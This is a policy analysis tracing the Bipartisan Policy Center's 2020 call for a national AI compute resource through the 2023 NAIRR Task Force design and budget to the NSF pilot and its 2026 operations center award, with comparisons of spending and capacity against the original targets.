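# The Bipartisan Policy Center on the National AI Research Resource and the CREATE AI Act

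## The Bipartisan Policy Center's 2020 proposal for shared AI computing

The Bipartisan Policy Center (BPC) is a Washington think tank that drafts policy proposals meant to win support from both parties. Four former Senate majority leaders, Howard Baker, Tom Daschle, Bob Dole and George Mitchell, founded it in 2007, according to the Hewlett Foundation's grant notice *Bipartisan Policy Center* (2012). It works on subjects from housing to elections, and its 2024 revenue was $35.7 million, according to its *Annual Report 2024*. A separate advocacy partner, BPC Action, urges Congress to act on particular measures, so its support for a bill is distinct from a recommendation in a BPC paper. In December 2024, BPC Action called for a bipartisan congressional task force on AI to continue.

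Compute is the processing power, mostly from specialized chips, needed to train, run and study AI models. The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) is a shared federal program that gives researchers and educators compute, data, models and training. The National Science Foundation (NSF) leads it and launched a trial version on January 24, 2024.

Congress handles a program like this in two steps. An authorization law creates the program or permits spending on it, and an appropriation law provides the money, so a program can exist in law and have nothing to spend. Research money usually comes through the annual appropriations process, where it is spread across nine of the twelve regular spending bills by the Congressional Research Service's count.

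### The argument of the white paper

In 2020 the Bipartisan Policy Center (BPC) published four white papers on AI, covering the workforce, national security, research and development (R&D), and ethics. Representatives Will Hurd, a Texas Republican, and Robin Kelly, an Illinois Democrat, worked with BPC on the papers for about a year, meeting with companies, academics, civil society groups and officials. The R&D paper, *Cementing American Artificial Intelligence Leadership*, contains the proposal for shared computing. BPC wrote it with the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank that works on defense and foreign policy. The trade outlet MeriTalk described it as the third paper in a series that had begun on July 23.

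Deep learning, the method behind most current AI, trains a network of artificial neurons on very large numbers of examples. BPC and CNAS wrote that academics and startups often cannot get the data and computing power this takes, and that the compute needed for training runs was growing exponentially, but they did not quantify the shortage. *The Call for a National Research Cloud and the Competition Over Compute*, an essay by William Crumpler for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), cited an estimate that the compute in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months, a 300,000-fold rise between 2012 and 2018. Growth at the pace of Moore's law, the usual yardstick for progress in chips, would have been about sevenfold. Cloud prices were falling, but much more slowly than training compute was growing. Google had just spent around $1.5 million on computing for a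 single chatbot, Meena.

BPC next discussed how universities and companies divide research. Universities, often on federal grants, had historically done much of the basic research, while companies had done the applied work and brought the results to market. If basic research now needs computers and datasets that only companies have, universities can no longer do their part. Crumpler said that professors then get discouraged and leave for corporate labs, students lose their teachers, and risky long-term projects lose the place best suited to them.

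By then there was some evidence that academic computer science was under strain, though not all of it pointed to a lack of computing power. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which advised Congress and the president, reported in its *First Quarter Recommendations* (2020) that federal funding for computer science had grown 12.7% in five years while tenure-track positions in the field grew 118%. The commission said this mismatch had caused the acceptance rate for grant proposals to fall sharply and academics to leave for industry faster. More grants would fix much of that even without a shared computing resource.

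Finally, BPC and CNAS connected the universities' problem to national R&D spending. They reported that federal R&D spending fell from about 1.2% of GDP in 1976 to around 0.7% in 2018. Total American R&D, public and private, had been mostly flat as a share of GDP since 1996, while China's had quadrupled. The American share of the world's R&D fell from 69% in 1960 to 28% in 2016.

These figures, however, cover all research rather than AI specifically. The two think tanks conceded that the level of Chinese government spending on AI was unclear. The paper's most direct comparison of the two countries' AI firms was of corporate R&D. Alphabet, IBM, Facebook, Microsoft and Amazon spent a combined $80.5 billion in 2018, nearly nine times the $9.1 billion spent by Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, though these totals also include R&D unrelated to AI.

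### Recommendation 3 and its companions

The computing proposal is only a few lines long. In Recommendation 3, BPC and CNAS asked Congress to convene a task force, either one that others had already proposed or a similar one, to set up a "National Compute and Data Resource."

The task force was Stanford's idea. On March 28, 2020, John Etchemendy and Fei-Fei Li, the directors of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), published *National AI Research Resource*, which called for a government-led task force to set up a "National Research Cloud." The cloud would give academic researchers affordable high-end computing, large government datasets inside a secure environment, and expert help in using both. Etchemendy and Li argued that medical records from Medicare and the Veterans Administration, with privacy protected, could support research on cheaper and better care,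 and that weather data could improve crop and storm forecasts.

BPC attributed the call to Stanford and 22 university presidents and provosts, which is roughly right. According to Stanford's own account, which is probably the most reliable, Stanford HAI organized the leaders of 22 universities to sign a joint letter to the president and Congress, then held it back while campuses dealt with the pandemic. Crumpler wrote that the universities had submitted the letter, and VentureBeat's *AWS, Google, and Mozilla back national AI research cloud bill in Congress* (2020) reported that it was sent in 2019.

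BPC adopted the proposal more than it developed it, though it shifted the emphasis a little. Stanford wanted a close partnership with industry, whereas BPC and CNAS wrote of pooling compute and data that the government already owned or funded. They thought the pandemic had shown how easily this could happen, because the Department of Energy (DOE), NSF and NASA were helping to lead an effort that opened powerful supercomputers to COVID-19 researchers. Lending computer time for one emergency is much simpler than running a permanent service for every field. BPC and CNAS left the task force to work out the hard questions of what such a service would cost, who would run it, who would qualify and how to ration time.

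The recommendations around it were in some cases more specific:

- Congress and the White House should double federal AI R&D at once, then raise it to $25 billion a year by fiscal 2025. BPC and CNAS called this "realistic and doable," at about 19% of all federal R&D in the fiscal 2020 budget.
- Part of the money should go to new AI methods that need less data and less compute.
- Congress should create competitive grants for universities to build clusters of affordable graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI training, and open them to rural and underserved areas.
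- DOE should give academics more access to the supercomputers at its national laboratories.
- Data from federally funded research should be public as far as possible, with safeguards for personal information.

If the proposal on methods that need less computing power succeeded, universities would need less of the hardware that the other recommendations were meant to supply. BPC and CNAS also hoped that the GPU clusters would widen access to computing and let advanced research, and the startups that follow it, grow outside the existing AI hubs. Their model was a computing center in Massachusetts that several universities had built with the state and private companies. They also wanted Congress to extend rural broadband, since researchers need a good connection to use a remote supercomputer.

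### How far spending fell short

Fiscal 2025 is over, so the $25 billion target is easy to check. The federal Networking and Information Technology Research and Development (NITRD) program publishes the official count. The latest edition, NITRD (2026), came out in May 2026 and gives one total for research mainly about AI and another for the AI portion of other computing research.

| Fiscal year | Mainly AI | AI within other research | Total |
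|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, actual | $2.2 billion | $1.7 billion | $3.9 billion |
| 2025, estimated | $2.4 billion | $1.8 billion | $4.2 billion |
| 2026, requested | $1.8 billion | $1.0 billion | $2.8 billion |

The 2025 total is about a sixth of what BPC and CNAS asked for. It is about 2% of all federal R&D funding that year, which the Congressional Research Service puts at $192.2 billion. BPC and CNAS had envisioned roughly 19%.

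The comparison is inexact because the two counts are evidently based on different definitions of "AI research." NITRD's 2025 total includes less than $0.9 billion from the Pentagon, including its research agency DARPA, whereas BPC and CNAS started from a press estimate of about $4 billion in unclassified defense AI research for fiscal 2020. But adding another $4 billion to NITRD's total would still leave it at about a third of the target.

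The more modest request, for more research spending, was more successful. NSCAI had wanted non-defense AI research spending to double from about $1 billion to $2 billion, and BPC and CNAS endorsed that as the first step. By fiscal 2023 it had reached $3.1 billion in NITRD's earlier series. Some of the growth may reflect better bookkeeping, because agencies only began to count AI research consistently in 2019.

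Like BPC and CNAS, NSCAI aimed too high. Its 2021 final report called for $16 billion of non-defense AI research by fiscal 2025, but CSIS's *Federal R&D Funding Matters for U.S. AI Leadership* puts the actual amount at roughly $3.3 billion. The direction since then is mixed. The $2.8 billion for 2026 is only a request, and NITRD notes that actual spending in high-priority areas tends to exceed presidents' requests. For fiscal 2027, the White House proposed $1.2 billion for AI supercomputers alongside a 10% cut to non-defense R&D, as Brian Buntz (2026) reported in *The White House just proposed $1.5 trillion for Defense funding*.

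### Does an academic shortage mean a national one?

Even if BPC was right that university researchers lacked compute, that alone didn't mean the United States was losing ground. It would be losing ground only if American academics were worse off than their counterparts abroad, or if the work they could no longer do went undone instead of moving to American companies. BPC and CNAS offered no evidence that American academics were worse off. And when a professor leaves for Google, the country still has the researcher, although the university and its students lose out.

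Events since 2020 make the short-run version of the argument look weak. Federal spending was a fraction of the target, yet the United States kept its lead. *Securing America's AI Future* (2025), by BPC's co-author CNAS, cites an estimate that American firms invested $109.1 billion in AI in 2024, almost twelve times the Chinese figure. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* puts China's top models several months or more behind the American frontier.

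Defenders of public funding can reasonably reply that basic research takes a long time to produce results. Tess deBlanc-Knowles and Ryan Pan (2026), in *AI innovation*, attribute today's American lead to strong universities and decades of federal money for basic research. If they are right, the models of 2026 are a result of research budgets in the 1990s and 2000s, and any damage from underfunding universities in the 2020s will show up later. CSIS adds that companies underinvest in research whose benefits they can't capture, such as work on interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model), cybersecurity and privacy. A country with the top-ranked models could therefore still have too little of this research.

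This is a reasonable case for giving universities compute, but it rests on long-run and public benefits. The R&D statistics in the 2020 paper don't establish it, and they don't show how much of the benefit would come from shared computing rather than grants, salaries or data.

### Who paid for the papers

Nine companies funded the series: Amazon, Bank of America, Cotiviti, IEM, Johnson & Johnson, KPMG, Palantir, Prudential and Workday. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Acknowledgements for AI Whitepapers* lists them along with the people BPC consulted, who included staff of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Palantir, Google and NVIDIA, and two people from Stanford HAI. BPC stated that appearing on the list did not mean endorsing the findings.

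Amazon had an obvious interest in shared AI computing because AWS rents out computing power. In June 2020, AWS publicly backed a bill to create the task force, VentureBeat reported. When the NAIRR pilot began in 2024, NSF's *Democratizing the future of AI R&D* listed both AWS and Palantir as contributing partners.

Two of the companies that paid for the papers later became suppliers to the program that grew out of the proposal for shared computing, which is relevant when BPC's paper is cited as a neutral party's view. This does not show that the funders shaped Recommendation 3. Stanford had made the proposal first, and a cloud vendor would be less likely to propose pooling government machines than some other plan.

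### From the paper to the Task Force

Congress already had a bill when BPC's paper came out. In March 2020, NSCAI had recommended a task force study and a pilot for a "National AI Research Resource," the name that was eventually adopted. On June 4, Representative Anna Eshoo introduced the *National AI Research Resource Task Force Act of 2020* in the House with Anthony Gonzalez, an Ohio Republican, and Mikie Sherrill. It called for a twelve-member task force to study whether such a resource was feasible, according to AIP's summary of the bill.

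Hurd and Kelly pursued BPC's recommendations separately. On September 16 they introduced a concurrent resolution (a statement of opinion by both chambers) on national AI strategy. In *National AI Strategy Resolution a Critical Step*, BPC welcomed it as building on the four papers. The resolution drew 14 cosponsors, eight Democrats and six Republicans, but did not advance, according to ProPublica's *H.CON.RES.116* (2020). The House passed a House-only version, *H. Res. 1250* (2020), on December 8, four days after Hurd introduced it.

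BPC clearly influenced that text. The findings on exponentially growing compute, and on the "new wave" of advances that pooled government resources could bring, follow the white paper almost word for word. The House also took up rural GPUs, access to DOE laboratories, open research data and methods that use less compute. On the floor that day, Kelly (2020) called the resolution the culmination of over a year's work with BPC (*National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*).

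Some of the proposals were weakened to get the non-binding resolution passed. A general call for more investment replaced the $25 billion. BPC and CNAS had wanted a task force to establish the resource, but the House said only that Congress "should consider establishing" one.

The National AI Initiative Act of 2020 became law on January 1, 2021, as part of the annual defense authorization bill. One section, now in the U.S. Code as *National AI Research Resource Task Force*, required the director of NSF to set up the Task Force in coordination with the White House science office. The section authorized this work but did not fund it. "There's no funding yet," Michael Sellitto, the deputy director of Stanford HAI, said of the research cloud in the institute's *Congress Gets Serious About Artificial Intelligence* (2021).

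Sellitto also said that his institute could take some credit for the idea, which seems fair. Stanford published the call for it, NSCAI supplied the name, and Eshoo and her cosponsors wrote the bill. BPC took up the idea a few months later and helped get a bipartisan majority of the House to agree to a mild statement in its favor. It is hard to tell whether that made any difference to the defense bill. The Task Force began work in June 2021 and delivered its design and budget in January 2023.

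## The 2023 Task Force report and what it proposed to build

The Task Force had twelve members, four each from government, universities and private organizations. None were from BPC. The members included Fei-Fei Li, whose Stanford institute had called for the research cloud; Andrew Moore of Google Cloud; Oren Etzioni of the Allen Institute for AI; and Dan Stanzione, who ran the Texas Advanced Computing Center. NSF and the White House science office each supplied a co-chair. The last White House co-chair was Tess deBlanc-Knowles, who later co-wrote the 2026 defense of public research funding discussed above.

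The Task Force held 11 public meetings, heard from 65 experts and asked the public for written comments twice. The first request, in July 2021, drew 84 responses. The second followed its *NAIRR TF Interim Report 2022* (2022) and drew about two dozen. At a public listening session in June 2022, 13 of those who registered had asked to speak, but only eight did, and the session, scheduled for two hours, ended after about 55 minutes.

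The NAIRR Task Force's final report, *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023), concluded that NAIRR was feasible and advisable. It set four goals: to spur innovation, increase the diversity of talent, improve research capacity and advance trustworthy AI. BPC had based its case mainly on national competitiveness. The Task Force also made that case, noting that authors in China had overtaken Americans in citations of AI journal articles, but it put more weight on who gets to do the research. Black graduates earned 2% of the AI PhDs awarded to US residents in 2020 and Hispanic graduates earned 7%, while the two groups made up about 14% and 19% of the population.

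Shared computers may not change those numbers much, since many people leave the path to a PhD long before they need a GPU. The Task Force seems to have recognized this, because it suggested that agencies also start separate programs to bring new researchers into the field.

### Who would run it

The Task Force decided against giving NAIRR to a single agency because that agency would tend to neglect research outside its own mission. It borrowed a model from synchrotrons and neutron sources, large machines that scientists in many fields share. In that model, one agency manages the core facility, and partners pay for the experimental stations around it.

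A majority of the Task Force's members wanted NSF to administer NAIRR's core. An office of eight to ten federal employees inside NSF would manage the contracts. A Steering Committee of senior officials from agencies with a stake in AI research would set the strategy. The interim report had also included a board of directors, but the final report dropped it because two supervising bodies might give conflicting orders.

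The Operating Entity, a non-governmental organization or consortium, would do the daily work but would not run most of the computers. It would build a portal where users could log in once, find datasets, submit jobs and track their spending. It would also write the access rules, train users and staff a help desk. Four outside panels would advise it on science, technology, ethics and users' needs.

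Those would come from "resource providers" (universities, national laboratories and companies), with at least 18 once NAIRR was fully running. Agencies would choose new providers every two years and pay for them from their own budgets. This funding arrangement is probably the most fragile part of the design. Congress would have to fund the core through NSF and the hardware through several other agencies, and NSF might be unable to cover a shortfall at any of them.

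The Task Force wanted the NAIRR to include university machines, commercial cloud services and some experimental hardware. It wanted at least one supercomputer to be able to train a model with a trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns. Data and computers would be divided into two zones. NAIRR-Open would serve ordinary research and teaching, and NAIRR-Secure would hold sensitive material, such as health records, under stricter controls. NAIRR-Secure would probably open later because its legal problems would take longer to solve.

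### Who could use it, and on what terms

NAIRR would mainly serve US-based researchers, teachers and students at universities, nonprofits or government bodies. Small companies would qualify if they had federal research grants. BPC and CNAS had been concerned about startups in general, but a startup funded only by venture capital would get at most limited access for research in the public interest, or could buy spare computing time.

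Users would get credits for computing and storage, and there were two ways to obtain them. A federal agency could hand out credits along with its own research grants. Otherwise, researchers would apply to the Operating Entity, which would ask for more as the request grew:

- For about $1,000 of computing, enough for one class for a semester, applicants would fill in a simple form and hear back within two weeks.
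- For a large research project, they would submit a full proposal with an estimate of the computing needed, and expert panels would review these every quarter.

The Operating Entity's leaders could also give out 5–10% of the resources at their discretion. The Task Force had emergencies in mind, and cited the COVID-19 effort that had impressed BPC in 2020.

Privacy and civil rights review would apply to both data and projects. The Operating Entity and its Ethics Advisory Board would write criteria for judging proposals and publish them after the Steering Committee had reviewed them. Datasets with legal or discriminatory problems would be quarantined, and an archive of retired datasets would let researchers study their biases. Every user would take training before getting access and again each year. A public register would list each project's team, data and methods. The report's draft bill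 also called for audits of research done on NAIRR.

The Task Force described the review procedure in detail but left the criteria to the Operating Entity, so it is hard to tell whether the review would have stopped many projects or just added paperwork.

The schedule had four phases: choosing the Operating Entity, setting it up, opening an initial service and moving to full operation. The first would take a year. The Operating Entity would then have nine months to open a basic service, so most users would wait 21 months from the program's launch. Full operation would come by the fourth year. To shorten the wait, the Task Force proposed an optional pilot that would give researchers time on existing machines under temporary management. The pilot would wind down once the full system was working.

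### The $2.6 billion budget

The NAIRR Task Force estimated costs for six years, in 2022 dollars:

| | Resource providers | Operating Entity | Evaluation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | $375 million | $70 million | $5 million | $450 million |
| Years 2 to 6, each | $375 million | $60 million | $5 million | $440 million |
| Six years | $2.25 billion | $370 million | $30 million | $2.65 billion |

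The report gives the total as about $2.6 billion. The draft bill would have authorized $440 million a year for six years, or $2.64 billion, which excludes the extra $10 million the Operating Entity needed to start up.

The $375 million a year for resource providers would come as $750 million every two years. Each installment would fund a new group of providers for six years, and three groups would cost $2.25 billion. After that, about a third of the system would be replaced every two years so the hardware would not get too old.

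The Task Force expected a six-year award to spend about 45% on buying equipment and 55% on running it, including staff, power and maintenance. If every award followed that split, $2.25 billion would buy about $1 billion of equipment.

The Operating Entity's $60 million a year included $15 million for training and user support but only $5 million for integrating and curating data. Data repositories could also win provider awards, but the report never says how much of the provider money should go to data, even though BPC and CNAS had called for a resource that offered both compute and data.

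The Task Force based its estimate on one agency's spending on advanced computing in fiscal 2016–2021. Researchers had asked for more computing time than the agency could supply, an oversubscription of about 125%. Meeting the demand would have cost just over $1 billion for about 19,000 users, or $53 million per 1,000 users. This gives a figure for the shortage, which BPC and CNAS had not quantified. But it covers advanced computing in general rather than AI, and researchers presumably ask for more time when it is free.

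The Task Force then allowed for growth in the field and for data, software and training, without showing how these steps led to $2.25 billion. Either this budget was low or the Task Force's capacity target was optimistic. The target was enough computing for 150,000 researchers, including students, to have 1,000 hours each on a four-GPU machine. At $53 million per 1,000 users, $2.25 billion would serve about 42,000 people. The estimate doesn't account for falling GPU prices, which could close some of the gap, but it doesn't account for inflation either.

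The $5 million a year for evaluation is small but useful. An outside evaluator would compare NAIRR's results with what would have happened without it, for instance by looking at a similar research field that had no such resource. Advocates of shared computing had no such evidence in 2020.

### How the design compares with BPC's proposal

In 2020 the Bipartisan Policy Center and CNAS left cost, management, eligibility and rationing for a task force to work out. The 2023 report has an answer for each and also covers most of their other computing recommendations, at least in part.

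| BPC and CNAS, 2020 | Task Force, 2023 |
|---|---|
| Pool government-owned and government-funded compute and data | Included, along with commercial cloud services |
| Fund university GPU clusters open to rural and underserved areas | Partly included: universities could win provider awards, and underserved communities would get particular attention when NAIRR gave out time |
| Give academics more access to DOE supercomputers | Partly included: national laboratories could be providers, but their existing approval rules would still apply |
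| Make data from federal grants public | Included, as far as possible |
| Fund AI methods that need less data and compute | No dedicated funding |
| Spend $25 billion a year on federal AI R&D by fiscal 2025 | Outside the plan, which would cost about $440 million a year |

The Task Force mainly added the governance structure, the ethics review and the user support, though Stanford's original call had already included expert help for users. BPC and CNAS had also asked for several things that no computing program could provide, including rural broadband, tax incentives for corporate R&D, easier federal hiring of technologists and a White House subcommittee on AI standards. They wanted joint research with allied countries too, but the Task Force put off international cooperation until NAIRR was fully running.

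The overlap is weak evidence of BPC's influence. Congress had told the Task Force to plan for computing, curated datasets, educational tools and a user portal, so any report it wrote would have resembled Recommendation 3. Li's membership also gave Stanford a more direct way to influence the design than BPC had.

### What BPC said about it

BPC's list of its AI work, as of June 2023, includes no response to either of the Task Force's reports. BPC is also missing from the lists of respondents to the 2021 request for comments and to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and National Science Foundation's *Request for Information (RFI) on Implementing the Initial Findings and Recommendations* (2022). Two funders of BPC's 2020 papers, Palantir and Amazon's cloud business, responded to the 2021 request.

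The list is an appendix to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *AI Accountability Policy RFC*, a letter of June 12, 2023 to the Commerce Department. The letter is mostly about how to hold AI developers and users accountable, and it never mentions NAIRR or the Task Force. BPC did write that American leadership in trustworthy AI would need continued support for five things, including "expanded and diversified computing (including resources that help optimize data use)." It also wrote that Congress had made significant progress in line with BPC's earlier recommendations on R&D, but didn't specify which steps it meant.

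The letter shows that BPC still held its general position on computing in 2023, but not that it supported this design, this budget or NSF's role. BPC had mostly moved on to other topics. Between 2021 and 2023 it sent three sets of comments to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) on managing AI risks, and held four meetings with experts on AI impact assessments.

BPC probably came closest to the Task Force's subject in its work on data. In a 2023 explainer, it said researchers spend up to 80% of their time getting data into a usable form, and it asked for a federal standard for "AI-ready" data. The Task Force wanted the Operating Entity to define and label "analysis-ready" datasets. The two ideas are similar, but the letter's summary of the explainer does not connect the proposal to NAIRR.

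### Was the design too small?

NAIRR as designed would have narrowed the gap between universities and companies less than one would expect from its budget, because the largest training runs were growing so quickly.

The Task Force measured capacity against GPT-3, which OpenAI had released in 2020. At full capacity, NAIRR could serve 75,000 ordinary users and up to 120 teams a year working on GPT-3-sized problems, which implies roughly 625,000 hours on four-GPU machines for each team. One project 100 times larger would use about 40% of the whole system's annual capacity on the same hardware. The largest training runs would grow a hundredfold in under two years at the 3.4-month doubling time that Crumpler cited in 2020, or in under four years at half that pace.

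The award rules made this worse because a very large training run generally needs one tightly connected machine, and the Task Force capped each provider's award at $200 million, of which about $90 million would buy hardware. Eighteen providers would give users plenty of choice, but researchers couldn't easily combine their machines into one.

However, the Task Force was trying to serve a very large number of people, most of whom need far less computing power than a company training its next flagship model. Research on many of the subjects it wanted to encourage, such as auditing, testing and reducing bias, can often start from an existing model. NAIRR could also use an existing supercomputer as the trillion-parameter machine instead of buying one, and new hardware would arrive every two years.

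This is a good answer for teaching and most academic projects. It's weaker for questions that come up only in the largest models. Academics would need access to the companies' own systems to study those questions, but the Task Force mentioned models only as something companies might choose to contribute in exchange for time on NAIRR.

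## The NSF pilot from 2024 and what it has delivered

The Task Force had proposed a pilot as an optional stopgap while the full system was being set up, and so far the pilot is most of what exists. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, gave NSF 90 days to launch one. NSF did so on January 24, 2024, with 10 other federal agencies and 25 companies, nonprofits and foundations. FedScoop reported that the pilot was to run for two years as a "proof of concept" for the full-scale version.

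Congress had not funded the $2.6 billion plan, so NSF had to find other support. According to AIP, Tess deBlanc-Knowles, the former Task Force co-chair who had by then moved to NSF, told a hearing that the money would come from existing agency resources, supplemented by in-kind contributions from companies. In-kind contributions are non-cash support such as computing time, software and staff help.

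### How researchers get access

NSF divided the pilot into four parts:

- NAIRR Open gives researchers computing and other resources for open AI research.
- NAIRR Secure, which the National Institutes of Health and DOE lead together, is for research that needs privacy or security protections.
- NAIRR Software works on making AI programs and tools usable across the pilot's different machines.
- NAIRR Classroom supports teaching, training and outreach.

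NSF has since changed the name of "Open" to "NAIRR for Research" and "Software" to "NAIRR Data and Models." It also now lists expanding the AI workforce as a goal, instead of the Task Force's goal of increasing the diversity of talent in AI.

Researchers start at an online portal, nairrpilot.org. They can use open datasets and open models right away, but they have to apply for supercomputer time and for some companies' models, according to NSF's brochure *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*. Successful applicants get an allocation, such as hours on a particular supercomputer, cloud credits or access to a commercial model. The first round, in January 2024, offered initial access, and NSF planned a broader call for applications that spring, covering everything the partners had contributed. Early on, NSF gave priority to research on safe and trustworthy AI and to uses of AI in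 health care, the environment and infrastructure.

One of the projects was KnotGym, from Cornell University. The researchers received computing through what NSF calls a startup allocation. They used it to build on a 3D virtual environment in which an AI model looks at images of a rope and tries to tie a knot, untie it or turn it into a different one. The team trained and tested several AI approaches on many types of knots. The models did well at simple untying but got worse as the knots became more complex, which points to a weakness in spatial reasoning that matters for robotics. The team presented the work at NeurIPS, one of the main AI research conferences, according to NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years*.

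This result is useful, and the team didn't need to train a model as large as a company's flagship to get it. But NSF doesn't say how large the allocation was or what the team would have done without it.

### How many people have used it

The pilot quickly outgrew its initial expectations.

| Date | Reported use |
|---|---|
| Launch, January 2024 | 25 to 50 projects expected |
| House hearing, 2025 | More than 150 grants of resources |
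| September 2025 | More than 400 research teams |
| 2026, two years after launch | More than 600 research teams and 6,000 students |
| September 1, 2026 | More than 800 research projects |

The hearing figure comes from NYU Tandon's *NAIRR ‘Essential’ to maintain US leadership in AI, experts say*, and the latest figure comes from NSF. NSF's September announcement gives only "thousands" of innovators and students, so 6,000 is still the most recent specific number for students. On the same day, *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) gave a total of about 900 research teams and educators. That total probably differs because it includes teachers.

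The users come from all 50 states, Washington, D.C. and Puerto Rico. This is decent evidence of broad reach, though a state counts even if it has only one small project.

The Task Force's target for the full design was enough computing for 150,000 researchers, including students. Even if each of the 900 teams had five members, the pilot would have reached about 10,500 people in two and a half years, including the 6,000 students. That is about 7% of the target.

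NSF has said that the pilot demonstrated demand for a national AI resource. The growth in projects suggests this, but that growth also depends on how much computing NSF had available. The number of good applications NSF turned down would be a better measure of the computing shortage.

### The computers behind the pilot

The pilot's biggest machine at launch was Summit, a DOE supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee that was the fastest in the world when it came online in 2018. DOE had planned to retire it after five years but kept it running through 2024 because scientists still wanted to use it and the lab had the space, according to the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility's *Summit's bonus year of scientific achievement* (2024).

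In the BPC report *Accelerating AI Sustainability and Innovation at the Department of Energy*, Das (2024) wrote that DOE was providing about 90% of the pilot's computing capacity, which is the best available figure for its share. She cited an estimate that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology had published in May. She also called Summit the most powerful supercomputer supporting NAIRR.

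That was accurate when BPC published the report in September 2024, but it soon went out of date. Oak Ridge National Laboratory (2024) announced plans to decommission Summit on November 15. If DOE's 90% was mostly Summit, the pilot would lose most of its original capacity within ten months of opening. NSF's main NAIRR page still lists Summit as DOE's contribution, so it doesn't reliably show what researchers can get today.

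The 90% figure may also overstate what NAIRR users received while Summit was running. Oak Ridge gave 108 projects more than 19 million hours on Summit under a separate program that ran from January to October 2024. If those are node-hours, the unit Oak Ridge usually uses, they amount to more than half of what Summit's 4,608 servers could supply in that time. NAIRR users would have had to share the rest.

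Companies also made substantial contributions:

- NVIDIA pledged $30 million in support, including $24 million of computing on its cloud service.
- Microsoft pledged $20 million in cloud credits.
- OpenAI pledged up to $1.25 million in access to its models.
- Anthropic offered 10 researchers working on climate change access to its Claude model.
- Vocareum, an education company, pledged $2.4 million in notebooks and cloud resources for 20,000 students.

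The contributions with a stated dollar value total about $57 million. That is about 15% of the $375 million a year that the Task Force wanted to spend on resource providers, and the companies' contributions cover the whole pilot rather than one year. They are also presumably valued at near list price, which would overstate their cost to the companies.

Another partner pledged one million GPU-hours, equivalent to running about 114 chips for a year. The Task Force had planned for roughly 600 million GPU-hours a year. Newer chips do more work per hour, so the gap in computing power is smaller than the gap in hours, but it's still very large.

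Summit would not have closed the gap with industry either. It had 27,648 GPUs and used 13 megawatts of power, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Oak Ridge National Laboratory to retire Summit supercomputer in November 2024*. The largest corporate AI data centers now use hundreds of megawatts. Their chips are also several generations newer and do more computing per watt, so comparing power understates the gap.

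### What BPC said about the pilot

The Bipartisan Policy Center (BPC) first discussed the executive order's plan for NAIRR on December 11, 2023, about six weeks before the pilot launched. Its *Key Takeaways* listed the plan among ten points, under "Public-Private Innovation," and said the order aimed to speed up AI research through public-private collaboration, including NAIRR. BPC said the order's overall approach was in line with its own recommendations but didn't assess NAIRR separately.

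BPC also warned that future presidents can revoke executive orders, and that agencies had verifiably carried out less than 40% of the actions that earlier AI orders required. It wanted Congress to pass durable, bipartisan legislation on AI more generally.

In May 2024, four senators published a roadmap for AI policy. The Bipartisan Policy Center's response, *BPC Applauds the Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Policy in the U.S. Senate*, does not mention NAIRR, though the pilot was then four months old. It urges Congress to think more strategically about how DOE and its laboratories could advance a national AI strategy, and to build on existing federal programs.

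Das's September 2024 report is BPC's most direct statement on the pilot. She used the pilot as an example of how other agencies' AI programs rely on DOE. By her account, Summit let NAIRR users run the most demanding calculations and work with sensitive data in a secure environment. She also wrote that researchers at institutions without their own supercomputers would benefit from DOE's facilities, which is similar to the argument BPC made about access in 2020.

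But the report is about DOE, and it makes no recommendation on NAIRR's budget or future. Although BPC described the pilot favorably, citing this report as an endorsement of NSF's program would be a stretch.

### How it outlasted the executive order

BPC's warning about executive orders proved right. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, and New America calls it "now-revoked" in its comments on the new administration's AI plan. The pilot continued anyway, probably in part because NSF was already running it with its own resources and had more than two dozen outside partners, including most of the big AI companies.

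The Trump administration then adopted the program. Its July 2025 AI Action Plan (ETO AGORA, *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025) included the NAIRR pilot in its plans to widen access to computing for startups and academics. Its main proposal was to improve the financial market for compute, with something like the spot and forward markets that exist for commodities, because cloud companies often require long contracts that academics can't afford.

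This approach differs from BPC's 2020 proposal to pool government-owned computing. A better market would help researchers who have some money and need a short contract, but those with no computing budget would still need an allocation.

In September 2025, NSF asked for proposals to run a permanent operations center. Full proposals were due on February 4, 2026, according to NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025). The pilot was due to expire in January 2026, but NSF is now making it a lasting part of its research infrastructure, as Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure* reported.

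On September 1, 2026, NSF announced the San Diego Supercomputer Center as the winner. It will work with the Texas Advanced Computing Center, whose director, Dan Stanzione, served on the Task Force. The new center will run the portal, coordinate the providers, train and support users, and take over suitable functions from the pilot. Those are most of the jobs the Task Force had given its Operating Entity. Neither NSF's announcement nor San Diego's mentions the outside evaluator the Task Force had also wanted.

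The award came 31 months after the pilot opened, but the Task Force had expected a basic permanent service within 21 months of the program's launch.

NSF also announced $100 million for State and Regional AI Infrastructure Hubs on August 4, 2026. NSF says state and local governments, universities, companies and philanthropies will form regional partnerships to provide computing and train people to use it. The Operations Center will coordinate with them. The hubs are probably the closest thing so far to BPC's 2020 recommendation for GPU clusters outside the existing AI centers. Their mix of partners would be similar to that of the Massachusetts center BPC used as its model.

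NAIRR now operates alongside a DOE-led program, the Genesis Mission, which aims to speed up scientific discovery with AI. President Trump created it by executive order and put DOE and the White House science office in charge, according to testimony by the Department of Energy (2025). Ashley Atkins, the Operations Center's deputy director, said the center is aligned with the mission because it gives the wider research community access to computing, data and training. She did not mention any transfer of money or computer time from Genesis to NAIRR.

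### How much money NAIRR has

The Operations Center award is $35 million over five years, as Bruch reported. A year earlier, Tech Brew's *A government resource for AI research will get a new operation center* (2025) had reported that NSF planned to spend $35 million annually. The actual award is $7 million a year, about an eighth of the $60 million the Task Force had budgeted for the Operating Entity.

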